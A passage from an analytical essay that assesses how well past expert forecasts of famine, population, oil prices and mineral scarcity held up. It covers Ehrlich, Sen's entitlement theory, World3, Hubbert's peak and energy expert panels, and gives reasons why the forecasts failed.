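| South Asia | 2,017 | 1,986 | 2,205 | 2,403 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,058 | 2,079 | 2,057 | 2,195 |

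According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), food per person has risen on every continent over the past 60 years, and Ehrlich's warning was already out of date when he made it. But South Asia had slightly less food per person in the mid-1970s than ten years earlier, and sub-Saharan Africa made no progress for two decades. Someone checking the pessimists' forecasts in 1975 would have found neither mass famine nor abundant food.

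India was the main test of the famine forecasts. Its wheat yields rose from 0.8–0.9 tons per hectare in the mid-1960s to 1.3 tons in 1970–71, 1.6 tons in 1980–81 and 2.3 tons in 1990–91. Wheat output tripled from 12 million tons in 1964–65 to 36 million in 1980–81. But wheat was a smaller crop than rice, and rice yields rose more slowly, so total grain output grew by about a third between 1967–68 and 1980–81, slightly faster than population.

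Ehrlich cited several specific forecasts about India, which are easier to mark than his own:

- The agricultural statistician Louis Bean gave odds of two to one that India would harvest between 88 and 96 million tons of grain a year for the next two to three years. The harvests were 94, 99.5 and 108 million tons. One was inside the range and two were above it.
- Raymond Ewell, a chemist who had worked on India's fertiliser supply, did not see how India could feed another 200 million people by 1980, though he thought it might by 1990. India added roughly 175 million by 1980 and fed them about as well, or as badly, as before.
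- Madan Kaul, a diplomat at an Indian embassy, hoped that India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, which Ehrlich dismissed as a fantasy. Net grain imports fell from about 10 million tons in 1966 to about 2 million in 1971 and to nothing in 1972. They rose again after poor monsoons, and India did not stop depending on them until the late 1970s.

The forecasters who gave numbers were too pessimistic about India, but they were off by years or by a tenth of a harvest. The FAO's projection of grain imports was also of the right order of magnitude. By the mid-1980s, developing countries were importing tens of millions of tons of grain a year. Many of the importers had rising incomes, and their people were eating more meat and bread. Optimists were wrong too, including the governments at the Rome conference that resolved that within a decade no child would go to bed hungry.

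### Famine without a national shortage

Ehrlich and the Paddocks compared total food with total population and predicted famine where food would fall short. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) why a famine can happen without a shortfall and a shortfall need not cause a famine. People eat what they can grow, buy with their wages, get by trading their goods or receive from the state. Sen called these their entitlements, and a family can lose them while the country has as much food as ever.

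Bangladesh in 1974 is his clearest case. More grain was available per person that year than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. Summer floods destroyed much of the farm work that landless labourers lived on, while hoarding and the expectation of a poor harvest drove up the price of rice. Many labourers could no longer afford enough food and starved before the damaged crop was due to be harvested. The United States had also held back food aid because Bangladesh was selling jute sacks to Cuba. The government counted 26,000 deaths, but some researchers estimate more than a million.

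Sen found something similar in the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973. Ethiopia's national food output was close to normal, and food prices in Wollo hardly rose, because herders and farmers who had lost their animals and crops had nothing left to buy food with. Some food even left the province. Garcia (1981), in *Nature Pleads Not Guilty*, described a drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, that was no worse than some earlier in the century but led to famine for millions when it peaked in 1972.

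Critics have disputed parts of Sen's evidence, especially the harvest figures for Bengal in 1943, where the true crop may have been much smaller than the official one. Food output clearly mattered in Ethiopia from 1983 to 1985, when drought ruined harvests in the north and between 400,000 and a million people died. But the government, which was fighting rebels in the same regions, made the famine far worse by burning crops, bombing markets and blocking relief. These cases don't refute Sen, who claimed only that a fall in total food supply is neither necessary nor sufficient for famine.

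An accurate forecast of world grain output was therefore not enough to predict famine. The USDA's economists were right that production would stay ahead of population, but this did not mean that Bangladeshi labourers or Ethiopian herders were safe.

### Did the warnings avert the famine?

Ehrlich later defended the book in several ways. In 2006 he told VOA that his warnings, along with those of others, had helped bring about changes that reduced the number of large famines, and he called the book "sort of the trigger". This defence is plausible in principle, but it can be checked against dates.

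| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1944 | Borlaug joins the Rockefeller Foundation's crop programme in Mexico |
| 1960 | The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines |
| 1963 | Borlaug visits India, which begins testing Mexican dwarf wheat |
| 1966 | India imports 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed; the rice institute releases its high-yield variety IR8 |
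| 1967 | The Paddocks publish *Famine 1975!* |
| March 1968 | William Gaud, head of the US aid agency, uses the phrase "Green Revolution" in a speech |
| May 1968 | Ehrlich publishes *The Population Bomb* |

When Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* went on sale, Indian farmers were harvesting a record 16.5 million tons of wheat, a third more than the previous best. The book attracted little attention at first, according to Smithsonian Magazine. By 1971 it had sold more than 2 million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, but the new wheat was by then established in northern India. Ehrlich mentions 16 million acres in the book, so the programme was already well under way while he was writing.

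Population control doesn't support the defence for the 1970s either. Preventing a birth in 1970 meant only one fewer small child to feed for the rest of the decade, and Ehrlich himself wrote that even drastic measures would need decades to work. He also forecast hundreds of millions of deaths "in spite of any crash programs", so if such programmes did prevent the deaths, that part of the forecast was wrong. Forty years after the book, in Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, he gave the simpler explanation that the Green Revolution had been "more successful than we expected".

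Ehrlich's other defence was that the deaths did occur, spread out over time. He told VOA that 10 to 15 million people a year were dying who would have lived on adequate diets, and in a later Climate One interview he put the total since 1968 at between 200 and 500 million. Hunger has contributed to a great many deaths, mostly of young children with infections. But Ehrlich had forecast a sharp rise in deaths within about a decade, and had said that existing misery would continue steadily if the optimists were right.

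The word "starving" helped to blur this difference. In the 1970s Time described at least 60% of the 2.5 billion people in poor countries as malnourished and another 20% as starving. If those 500 million people had literally been starving, most would have died within months. Around 1981, according to Wilson Quarterly's *America and World Hunger*, the FAO estimated that about half a billion people had severe malnutrition, and the World Bank that well over a billion did not get enough food. The two bodies measured different degrees of hunger, and neither figure is a count of people dying in a famine.

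The defence is stronger for earlier and more specialised warnings. The geographer Pierre Desrochers places Ehrlich's book at the end of a long line of works that raised alarm about population and food. In 1959 a team of American experts warned that India would face a large grain shortfall by 1965–66, and such worries helped persuade foundations and governments to fund crop research.

The Packer's *How an American With a Knack for Math Saved India From Famine* recounts that Brown, working in Delhi in 1965, estimated that India's next harvest would fall at least 10 million tons short of the 95 million tons the government thought it needed. The true shortfall was more than 20 million tons. The Johnson administration acted on his warning, and in 1966 the United States shipped about nine million tons of wheat to India, a quarter of the American crop. Drought still brought severe hunger to Bihar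 in 1966 and 1967, but the official count of starvation deaths was in the low thousands.

The policy that the Paddocks recommended, and Ehrlich endorsed, would have ended those shipments. Officials and economists were still debating triage in 1975, when Alan Berg, a nutrition specialist at the World Bank, drafted a reply to its supporters in *Fear of Trying* (Berg, 1975). In his wager, Ehrlich counted only the benefits of acting on a false alarm, but acting on this one also involved coercion. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recalls that Ehrlich wanted Washington to press India to sterilise men with large families, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments. In a single year, 1976–77, India's government sterilised about 8 million people, many of them under threat of losing jobs, land or rations. The government had its own reasons and years of encouragement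 from Western donors, so no one book was responsible.

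## How well did experts forecast oil and mineral scarcity?

While biologists were warning of famine, other specialists expected the world to run short of oil and metals. These forecasts are harder to judge than population forecasts because a mineral almost never runs out. Instead, its price rises, companies find more, buyers use less, and the price often falls again. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict how much of a mineral people will use but get its price wrong.

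Experts' price forecasts have been much less accurate than official population projections, and they erred in both directions. In the early 1980s, panels of energy specialists predicted an oil price for 2000 that was several times too high. Around 2000, official forecasters predicted a price for 2010 that was far too low.

### The Limits to Growth

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a computer model called World3 to calculate how the world economy might develop until 2100. The Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists, officials and scientists, commissioned the work. The book sold millions of copies, but it presented one team's projection, not the view of a panel or a profession.

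World3 consists of stocks (quantities that build up or run down) and the flows that change them. The main stocks are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, pollution and non-renewable resources. Births add to the population and deaths reduce it, while investment adds to capital and wear reduces it. The size of a stock affects the flows, which creates feedback loops. More factories can produce more machines for building factories, so capital tends to grow exponentially. Other loops hold growth back, such as when population growth leaves less food per person, which raises the death rate.

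In the "standard run", the Meadows team assumed that the relationships behind growth since 1900 would stay the same. They treated all fuels and minerals as a single stock, enough for about 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. The run ends in collapse, in four steps:

1. Industry grows and uses up the stock faster every year.
2. Companies have to work poorer and deeper deposits. Extraction takes 5% of industrial capital while at least 60% of the stock is left, 10% when half is left, and 50% when only 30% is left.
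3. Too little capital remains for new factories to replace the ones that wear out, so industrial output falls.
4. Farms get less fertiliser and machinery, food per person falls, and the death rate rises.

Industrial output peaks early in the twenty-first century, and population peaks a couple of decades later. With the initial resources doubled, growth lasts longer and pollution causes the collapse instead.

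Meadows and colleagues cautioned that their graphs showed tendencies, not exact values for particular years. But they also concluded that growth would end within a hundred years, by 2072, if existing trends continued, so it is fair to treat the standard run as a forecast.

### The reserve index and copper

The book's table of 19 fuels and metals has attracted more ridicule than the model. For each material, Meadows and colleagues gave a static index, the number of years that known reserves would last at the current rate of use, and an exponential index, which allows for growth in use.

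The formula for the exponential index takes a few lines to derive. Call the reserves R, current yearly use C and the growth rate of use r. After t years, yearly use is C × e^(rt). Adding up all use until year T gives

C × (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r

The reserves run out when this total equals R. Dividing both sides by C, and writing s for the static index R ÷ C, gives (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r = s, and therefore

T = ln(r × s + 1) ÷ r

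For copper, the table lists reserves of 308 million tons, a static index of 36 years and growth of 4.6% a year. The growth rate matches the rise in world mine output from about 2.4 million tonnes in 1950 to about 6 million in 1970. The static index looks a little short, because the reserves, which are in American short tons, come to about 279 million tonnes, or 46 years of mine output at the 1970 rate. The compilers probably counted some recycled copper in yearly use.

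With the book's inputs, r × s is 0.046 × 36 = 1.656. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.977, and dividing that by 0.046 gives 21 years. Using a static index of 46 years instead of 36 gives 25 years. In both cases, known reserves would have run out in the 1990s.

By 1991 miners had extracted only about 160 million tonnes of copper, because output had grown by about 2% a year instead of 4.6%. The US Bureau of Mines listed more than 300 million tonnes of reserves that year, more than in 1970. In 2024 mines produced about 23 million tonnes, and the US Geological Survey put reserves at 980 million, enough for 43 years at that rate. By then the world had mined close to 700 million tonnes since 1970, about two and a half times the reserves in the table. After inflation, copper cost roughly the same as in 1970.

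Reserves grow because the term covers only ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit. A company with forty years of ore has little reason to pay for more exploration. A higher price or a cheaper process also turns rock that was unprofitable to mine into reserves.

Critics often misread *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows and colleagues, 1972) as predicting that gold would run out by 1981 and oil by 1992. Those dates come from adding to 1972 the book's exponential index, the number of years known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. The next column of the table repeats the calculation with five times the known reserves. The book does say that most of the important resources would be "extremely costly" a century later, which nobody can check yet.

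The table's main weakness is that readers could easily conclude from it that even huge discoveries would add only a few decades of supply. Five times as much copper lasts 48 years instead of 21, because exponential growth uses up the extra quickly. That conclusion holds only if copper use keeps growing at 4.6% a year as the metal becomes scarcer, and it did not.

### Has World3 matched the data?

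The economist William Nordhaus published the best-known early critique, *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data*, in 1973. It addressed World2, a simpler model that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester had built before World3. Nordhaus objected that Forrester had taken none of the model's relationships from data. In World2, population grew faster as people became richer, although rich countries had the lowest birth rates. Forrester had also left out technical progress and the replacement of scarce materials by plentiful ones. When Nordhaus changed these assumptions, the model no longer produced a collapse.

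Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had misread the population equations. Each equation described the effect of one factor with the others held constant, but he had compared it with countries that differed in all of them at once. The Meadows team had also made desired family size fall with rising income in World3. The objection about resources still applied. According to Craig, Gadgil and Koomey's *What Can History Teach Us* (2002), critics found that World3 no longer tended to collapse once they allowed for innovation and substitution.

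Later researchers compared World3's output with what happened. In 2008 Graham Turner found that data for 1970 to 2000 followed the standard run more closely than two more hopeful scenarios, one with rapid technical progress and one with deliberate limits on growth. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in 2021 with two more decades of data. The data now best matched a scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and the one with rapid technical progress, which does not. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues re-estimated the model's parameters to fit recent data. Their version still overshoots and collapses, but most peaks are slightly higher and come a few years later than in the original.

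These matches are weaker evidence than they seem. The main scenarios all show growth until about 2020, so the data can hardly show whether growth is about to stop. As with the UN's 1968 population projection, a close early match does not guarantee later accuracy. Nebel's result also follows partly from the structure of World3. A model with a fixed stock of resources will reach a limit whatever its parameters, so fitting it to a period of growth cannot test the assumption that the stock is fixed.

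Turner read the standard run's curves as showing industrial output per person falling from about 2015. Manufacturing output per person dipped in the pandemic year of 2020 but was higher in 2023 than in 2015, so the forecast downturn was at least several years too early. The forecast of population decline from about 2030 cannot be tested yet.

### Hubbert and the American peak

In 1956, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made the most admired forecast of oil scarcity. He reasoned that a region's oil output must start at zero, rise, and return to zero when the oil is gone. On a graph of yearly output, the area under the curve equals all the oil the region will ever produce. That total and the output so far therefore limit the shape the rest of the curve can take.

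Hubbert took two estimates of the total for the United States without Alaska. With 150 billion barrels, output would peak around 1965, and with 200 billion, around 1970. In later papers he used a formula:

yearly output = k × Q × (1 − Q ÷ U)

Here Q is the oil produced so far, U is the total that producers will ever extract, and k is the initial growth rate. Output peaks when Q reaches half of U. Q follows the same S-shaped curve that Pearl and Reed fitted to the American population.

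American output peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day, and Hubbert became famous. The date matched the forecast he had based on the larger of his two estimates of total American oil, which he considered optimistic, and actual output at the peak was about 17% above his curve. His other forecasts in the same paper did worse. He expected world output to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, but the world produced about twice that in 2000, and output kept rising.

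*Lessons of an Oil Market Analyst* (Lynch, 2019) also describes a failed forecast for natural gas. Hubbert extrapolated the fall in American gas production after the early 1970s to zero around 2000, although part of that fall came from customers using less gas because prices were high. Lynch has criticised such forecasts for decades and is not a neutral judge, but American gas output did later pass its old peak.

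The oil forecast held for almost forty years. American output fell to 5 million barrels a day in 2008, with a pause when Alaskan fields opened. Companies then began to produce oil from previously unprofitable shale by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid. Annual output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024. The states that Hubbert covered have now produced well over 200 billion barrels. He was right about the oil that companies of his day knew how to extract, but his method could not account for oil that became accessible with new techniques.

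### The peak oil warnings of the 2000s

Several geologists applied Hubbert's method to the whole world. In *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère forecast that output of conventional oil, the kind that flows from ordinary wells, would start to fall before 2010. Kenneth Deffeyes, a former colleague of Hubbert's at Shell, predicted that world oil output would peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005. These forecasters were a vocal minority, and the main official agencies disagreed with them.

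For a few years the minority seemed to be right. World crude output hardly grew after 2005, and the price reached $147 a barrel in July 2008. Then American shale output rose. Total production of oil and similar liquids grew from about 85 million barrels a day in 2005 to more than 100 million in 2024.

The warnings were partly correct about conventional crude. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of oil-importing countries, considers its output to have peaked in 2008. Lynch maintains that conventional output has grown, though weakly, despite wars and political disruptions. Either way, the economic disaster that many peak oil writers expected did not happen.

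Official forecasters made large errors in the opposite direction. In 2000, according to Resilience's *Previous long-term government, industry oil forecasts badly overestimated supply*, the US Energy Information Administration projected an oil price of about $28 a barrel for 2010, adjusted for inflation. The International Energy Agency's forecast was 25 cents higher. The actual average in New York was $79.61, so both forecasts were about 65% too low. Resilience is sympathetic to the peak oil case, but these numbers are easy to check. The dissenters correctly predicted that oil would become much more expensive, but they were wrong that geology would keep the price high.

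### A panel of energy experts

The International Energy Workshop was much closer to a survey of AI researchers than either a single team's computer model or a group of like-minded geologists. Stanford University and an international research institute near Vienna set it up in 1981. Its organisers regularly asked government agencies, oil companies, universities and individual analysts for projections of oil prices, economic growth and energy use, and published the medians.

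Unlike respondents to an AI survey, most participants in the poll spoke for organisations, and they gave a single "surprise-free" path instead of probabilities. Most of the answers came from judgement and long internal discussions, and only a few came straight from formal models.

Manne and Schrattenholzer (1985), in *International Energy Workshop*, reported on the 1983 round, which had 78 respondents. On an inflation-adjusted index with the 1980 oil price set at 100, the median of 61 projections for 2000 was 148, and the range was 62 to 240. Only eight of the 61 projections were for a lower price in 2000 than in 1980.

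Measured by US import prices, the index for 2000 turned out to be about 44. All 61 projections were too high, the lowest by about 40%. The panel did no better for 1990, only seven years ahead. Its projections ran from 71 to 223, and the actual figure was about 43. The wide spread of projections was not a safe range for the future price, because the actual price fell below it in both years.

The organisers also discounted one of the lower forecasts, an IEA scenario in which the price fell until 1985 and then stayed flat, leaving it at 82 in 2000. Manne and Schrattenholzer considered the scenario a useful thought experiment but logically inconsistent, because demand at that price would exceed supply in the 1990s. The real price fell to about half that level, and supply kept up with demand.

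Later rounds show how the panel revised its forecasts as the price fell. The table compares the median forecast with the simplest one, that the price would not change.

| Year of poll | Oil price at the time (1980 = 100) | Median forecast for 2000 | Error of the median | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 100 | 175 | about +300% | about +130% |
| 1983 | 72 | 148 | about +240% | about +60% |
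| 1985 | 67 | 109 | about +150% | about +50% |
| 1997 | 35 | 39 | about −10% | about −20% |

In the 1980s, experts' price forecasts were less accurate than simply assuming the current price would not change. Demographers, by contrast, did better than simple methods in their long-range forecasts.

*International Energy Workshop* (Manne and Schrattenholzer, 1987) reports that the median forecast of the oil price in 2000 fell by almost 40% between 1981 and 1985, while the actual price fell by 33%. In both years, the median forecast implied that the price would rise by about 3% a year from its level at the time. The forecasters seem to have taken the current price and added a steady increase.

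In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling argued that the price of an exhaustible resource should rise at the rate of interest, since otherwise its owners would do better to sell it all now and invest the money. Schrattenholzer (1998), in *The International Energy Workshop*, thought this rule might explain the increase in the medians, though he doubted that it applied to a market as uncompetitive as oil. Lynch says economists should stop using it to predict mineral prices, which show no natural tendency to rise.

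The current price is the best starting point for a forecast if prices move like a random walk, with each year's change independent of the last. Manne and Schrattenholzer defended the panel on this ground in 1985, but conceded that energy analysts also had a "strong herd instinct". Their poll cannot separate the two explanations, because analysts who copied one another and analysts who independently started from the same price would have given similar answers.

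The random walk also gives a more realistic range. Manne and Schrattenholzer used price changes from 1970 to 1984, excluding the largest, to calculate that an interval with a two-thirds chance of containing the price in 2000 had to span more than a factor of three. Centred on the price at the time, such an interval would run from about 39 to 116, which includes the actual price in 2000.

The panel's record looked embarrassing long before 2000. When oil was selling for about $15, Schrattenholzer and Marchant (1996) noted in *The 1995 International Energy Workshop* that the panel's median forecast from 1981 for the price in 2000 was near $100 in 1990 dollars. In the panel's defence, they pointed out that some respondents in 1983 had foreseen a decline, and that a median doesn't show such minority views. But nobody in 1983 had a reliable way to tell which minority to believe.

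After the failures of the 1980s, the panel became more cautious, and then its forecasts were too low. The 1997 medians, in 1990 dollars, were $20 a barrel for 2000, $27 for 2010 and $28 for 2020. Actual prices were about $23, $50 and $21. However, 2020 was a pandemic year, and the 2019 price was about $33.

### Ten models with the same inputs

The Energy Modeling Forum, also at Stanford, ran a more controlled exercise in 1980 and 1981. It gave ten well-known models of the oil market the same assumptions about economic growth, oil resources, the cost of alternatives and how demand responds to price, and ran them through twelve scenarios.

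Gately, who built one of the ten models, reviewed the results in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (1986). No model projected a lower price in 2000 than in 1980 under any scenario. In a typical scenario, the projections for 2000 ranged from $40 to $80 in 1981 dollars, while the actual price was about $16. According to the Forum's final report, the main uncertainty was how fast real prices would rise, not whether they would.

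Even over the first five years, only three of the ten models showed a falling price, and each of those showed less than half the fall that occurred by 1985.

Modest errors in the models' inputs produced large errors in price because, in all ten, the oil exporters' cartel OPEC supplied whatever oil the rest of the world needed but did not produce. Suppose a model forecasts that the world will use 60 million barrels a day and that countries outside OPEC will produce 30 million, leaving 30 million for OPEC. If world demand turns out 10% lower, at 54 million, and the other countries produce 15% more, at 34.5 million, OPEC can sell only 19.5 million barrels a day, 35% less than forecast.

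This is close to what happened. According to Gately, demand for OPEC's oil fell by nearly 40% between 1979 and 1982. Most OPEC members cut output to support the price, and Saudi Arabia cut its own by more than 60%. Around the end of 1985 the Saudis and their neighbours stopped limiting their output to let the others sell more and raised production, and in the first half of 1986 the price fell to about $12 a barrel.

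Huntington (1994), in *Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s*, broke down the errors in forecasts made in 1980. Until 1986, most of the gap between projected and actual prices came from assuming too much growth in world income and too little supply outside OPEC. After 1986, the models' handling of demand also became a serious source of error. The modellers had misjudged how drivers and factory owners respond to expensive oil over many years, as they replace cars, boilers and machines.

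Gately gives more weight to demand even in the early years. He argues that the Forum's standard assumptions understated how much adjustment to the price rise of 1973–74 was still to come. Both accounts attribute much of the error to inputs that all ten teams had to use. Their unanimous forecast of rising prices was therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent forecasts would have been.

Forecasters of energy use made a similar mistake. The last official American forecast before the oil embargo, made in 1972, put the country's energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules. The actual figure was 103. An exajoule is roughly the energy in 160 million barrels of oil. Craig and colleagues found that a 1979 forecast by the economists Hudson and Jorgenson was still more than 60% too high, although its assumed prices for oil and electricity were almost exactly right. The economy had become more efficient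 in ways that price alone did not explain.

Not every specialist expected oil to become more expensive. In 1983 LMI, a consultancy working for the US Defense Department, compared 36 forecasts, which put the 1990 price anywhere from $24 to $133 in 1981 dollars, and concluded that forecasters had reached no consensus. The actual price was about $16, below all of these forecasts. But Arlon Tussing, one of the analysts whose work LMI recommended to the department, had argued that real prices might not exceed their 1980–81 level for the rest of the century, and they did not.

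Whether experts' forecasts were too high or too low depended on when they made them. In March 1974, after OPEC had raised its price, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that the Arab producers could not keep oil at $10 a barrel for long, even if they stopped producing altogether. Several models from 1974 and 1975 also implied that the new price was too high to last. By 1978 most analysts expected little change, but the price doubled in 1979–80. After that rise, the forecasts made in 1981 were high.

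The cycle later repeated. Lynch recalls that in a 2014 US government comparison, his oil price forecast was so far below the others that colleagues joked about it. Within about two years, the price had fallen by more than half.

Gately thought the Workshop panel had cut its long-range forecasts too far after 1981. He expected growing demand to push prices back up substantially over the following two decades. By 2006 the real price was more than twice its 1986 level, but most of that rise came after 2003. The lower forecasts he criticised were closer to the actual price in 2000.

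### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich accepted, together with the physicists John Harte and John Holdren. They picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each at September 1980 prices. If the basket cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference. If it cost less, they would pay him.

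The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The price of the basket fell to about $424, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon won partly because the bet began in 1980, when commodity prices were unusually high and a deep recession was soon to follow. The price of tin also collapsed in 1985, when the international body propping it up ran out of money. The investor Jeremy Grantham later calculated that if the bet had lasted until 2011, after a decade of rapid growth in Chinese demand, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

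Two groups of economists reran the bet over many ten-year periods since 1900 and got opposite answers. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski, in *Luck or Skill?* (2010), found that Ehrlich would have won about 60% of the time. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, in *Luck or Insight?* (2020), found that Simon would have won about 70% of the time.

The results differ mainly because Kiel's group adjusted metal prices for general inflation, as the bet did, while Pooley and Tupy divided them by hourly wages, which have risen faster than other prices. Metals have become easier for workers to afford over the century, but in a typical decade they did not become cheaper relative to other goods. Simon's view on affordability was well supported, but he was lucky to win the bet by so much.

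The Simon–Ehrlich bet is weak evidence about expert consensus because it involved only four people and one decade. It does show that the success of a ten-year price forecast can depend heavily on its starting year. In 2005, with oil at around $65 a barrel, the banker Matthew Simmons bet the journalist John Tierney and Simon's widow, Rita, that the price would average at least $200 in 2010, in 2005 dollars. It averaged about $71.

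## Why did the forecasts go wrong?

Demographers in the 1930s forecast too few people, and energy analysts in the early 1980s forecast oil prices that were far too high. Both groups expected the conditions of their own decade to last. Such extrapolation explains much of the record of failed forecasts, but forecasts about food and minerals failed more because forecasters neglected how people would adapt. There is little evidence of groupthink, partly because almost nobody collected the data that would show it.

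### Outdated assumptions

In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher compared fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that accuracy depended mainly on core assumptions, such as how many children people would have or how fast the economy would grow, and much less on the method used to turn those assumptions into a number.

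By the early 1980s, the international institute near Vienna that helped run the International Energy Workshop had spent several years and millions of dollars on computer projections of energy supply. According to Craig and colleagues, a visiting scholar named Will Keepin reproduced the results almost exactly with a few of the study's inputs and a hand calculator. He called the projections "opinion, rather than credible scientific analysis".

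Forecasters often keep using a core assumption after new data have contradicted it, a fault Ascher called assumption drag. Unlike extrapolation, which relies too heavily on the latest trend, assumption drag gives it too little weight. American demographers made both mistakes in turn. In the 1930s they expected low birth rates to continue. In 1947, after births had risen steeply, Pascal Whelpton's group still projected that the population would peak and decline. The Council on Contemporary Families' *Don't Panic* describes four projections that the Social Security Administration prepared in 1946. The population outgrew even the most optimistic of them.

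Demographers in 1947 had a good precedent for treating the rise in births after the Second World War as temporary, because births had also jumped after the First World War and then resumed falling.

Something similar may be happening now. The Concord Coalition's *Has the Baby Boom Gone Bust* reports that the trustees of the US Social Security programme assume women will go on having about two children each over their lives, because more births among older women will make up for the decline among younger ones. The annual fertility rate has been below two for more than a decade. The trustees could still be right if women are only postponing children, but nobody will know until today's young women have finished having them.

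### When trends break

American energy forecasts are the clearest example of extrapolation. Energy use had grown in step with the economy for decades before the 1973 oil embargo, and forecasters assumed this would continue. The official 1972 forecast assumed growth of 3.6% a year, about the rate of the previous two decades, and its estimate for 2000 was nearly twice the actual figure. Three years later, one of the forecasters who made it lowered the estimate from 201 to 172 exajoules to account for higher prices and new policies, but this was still two thirds too high.

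The engineer Chauncey Starr extended another trend, the share of the country's energy used to make electricity. It had grown by 2.6% a year, which implied 50% by 2000, but the actual share that year was 33%. At the rate Starr assumed, the share would have doubled from 50% to 100% by about 2027, and Americans would have been using all their energy to make electricity. Growth had to slow before then, but nobody could tell from the past data when it would.

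Extrapolation can produce forecasts that are too low or too high. Around 1960, forecasters typically expected the United States to use about 63 exajoules of energy in 1970, but it used 72. Their forecasts were 12% too low because growth sped up after they wrote. Forecasts from the 1970s were too high because growth slowed soon after they were made.

A forecast can also be right for a while because two such errors cancel. In 1963 the research institute Resources for the Future projected energy use through 2000. Growth was faster than it had assumed in the 1960s and slower after 1973, so its figure for 1980 was about right. Its medium projection for 2000 was 37% too high.

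### When do simple trends beat experts?

Simple rules predicted oil prices better than expert panels did in the 1980s. A simple rule also predicted national populations better than official projections did for the first ten years, though that comparison made the rule look better than it was. *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections*, written by Bureau staff, compared seventeen national forecasts starting between 1947 and 1994 with a naive model in which current rates continued, and found that the naive model was often more accurate.

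The Bureau's forecasters missed the turning points in fertility and immigration. A model with constant rates also misses every turning point, but it can still be more accurate because it never predicts a change in the wrong direction, which produces a larger error than predicting no change.

Even a simple forecasting rule requires a choice about what to hold constant. Populations have momentum, so assuming constant growth was much more accurate than assuming constant size. Oil prices lack that momentum, and assuming a constant price worked better. Anyone using such a rule therefore needs to know whether the level or the growth rate has been steady, and why.

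More elaborate statistical methods haven't reliably improved forecasts. Craig and colleagues cite a study of electric utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982. It found that econometric models, which link demand to prices and incomes, did no better than trend lines or judgement. Averages of several methods did better than any single method based on past data alone.

### How people adapt to scarcity

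When a fuel or metal becomes scarce, people respond in stages:

1. The price rises, because buyers want more than producers can sell at the old price.
2. Within weeks or months, buyers use a little less. They drive less or turn down the heating.
3. Over several years, they replace cars, boilers and machines with more efficient ones or switch to another material. Companies reopen poor deposits and look for new ones.
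4. Over a decade or more, engineers develop new methods of extraction, and governments change the rules.
5. Supply catches up and the price falls, which weakens the incentive for the next round.

The delay between these stages makes the response hard to measure in time. Economists describe it with an elasticity, e, the exponent that links price to use:

use after ÷ use before = (price after ÷ price before)^e

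Suppose the price elasticity of demand, e, is −0.05 in the first year and −0.5 after fifteen years. If the price doubles and stays there, use falls by about 3% in the first year and by about 29% after fifteen years. An analyst who estimates e from two years of data will conclude that people hardly respond to price, and will forecast a shortage that doesn't happen because people cut their use further in later years. Much of the error in the oil models of 1980 came from underestimating these slow responses.

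Prices explain only part of why Americans used less energy than forecast. Craig and colleagues report that forecasting models from about 1980 give the right figure for American energy use in 2000 only if the user enters energy prices several times higher than the real ones. Regulation also saved energy, as did technical progress that the models left out. Some needs were also close to satisfied. By the late 1970s nearly every home in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, and the state's energy commission correctly concluded that growth in electricity demand would slow.

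Official forecasters sometimes exclude adaptation on purpose. The US Energy Information Administration assumes in its main forecast that current laws stay in force, so that politicians can see what a change in the law would do. In its *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation*, the agency concedes that this "virtually guarantees" errors, because energy laws change considerably over the years.

Many pessimists considered adaptation and discounted it. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's growth would end as its cheap coal ran low. He considered petroleum as a substitute but rejected it because the supply looked smaller and less certain. The Paddocks likewise knew about the new wheat, and Ehrlich called the new seeds the best hope. Each of them was weighing a definite shortage against an uncertain remedy. It was prudent not to count on any one unproven invention,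 but there were many possible inventions, and only one or two had to work.

It is also easier to predict that people will adapt than to predict how. In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins described a scenario in which Americans used energy much more efficiently. His figure for total US energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right, while nearly all of the dozens of forecasts in a 1979 government review were too high. But he expected renewable sources to supply 26% of the energy and nuclear power none. Renewables supplied 7% and nuclear about 8%. His scenario also had energy use falling by then, but it grew by 1.7% a year in the 1990s.

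### How families adapt

When fewer children die, parents need fewer births to reach the family size they want. Parents who want three children to survive need about 4.3 births on average if 30% die young, and 3.3 if only 10% do. Births fall only after a delay, because parents must first notice that more children are surviving and then find a way to limit births. Schooling, city life and paid work for women also often reduce the number of children parents want.

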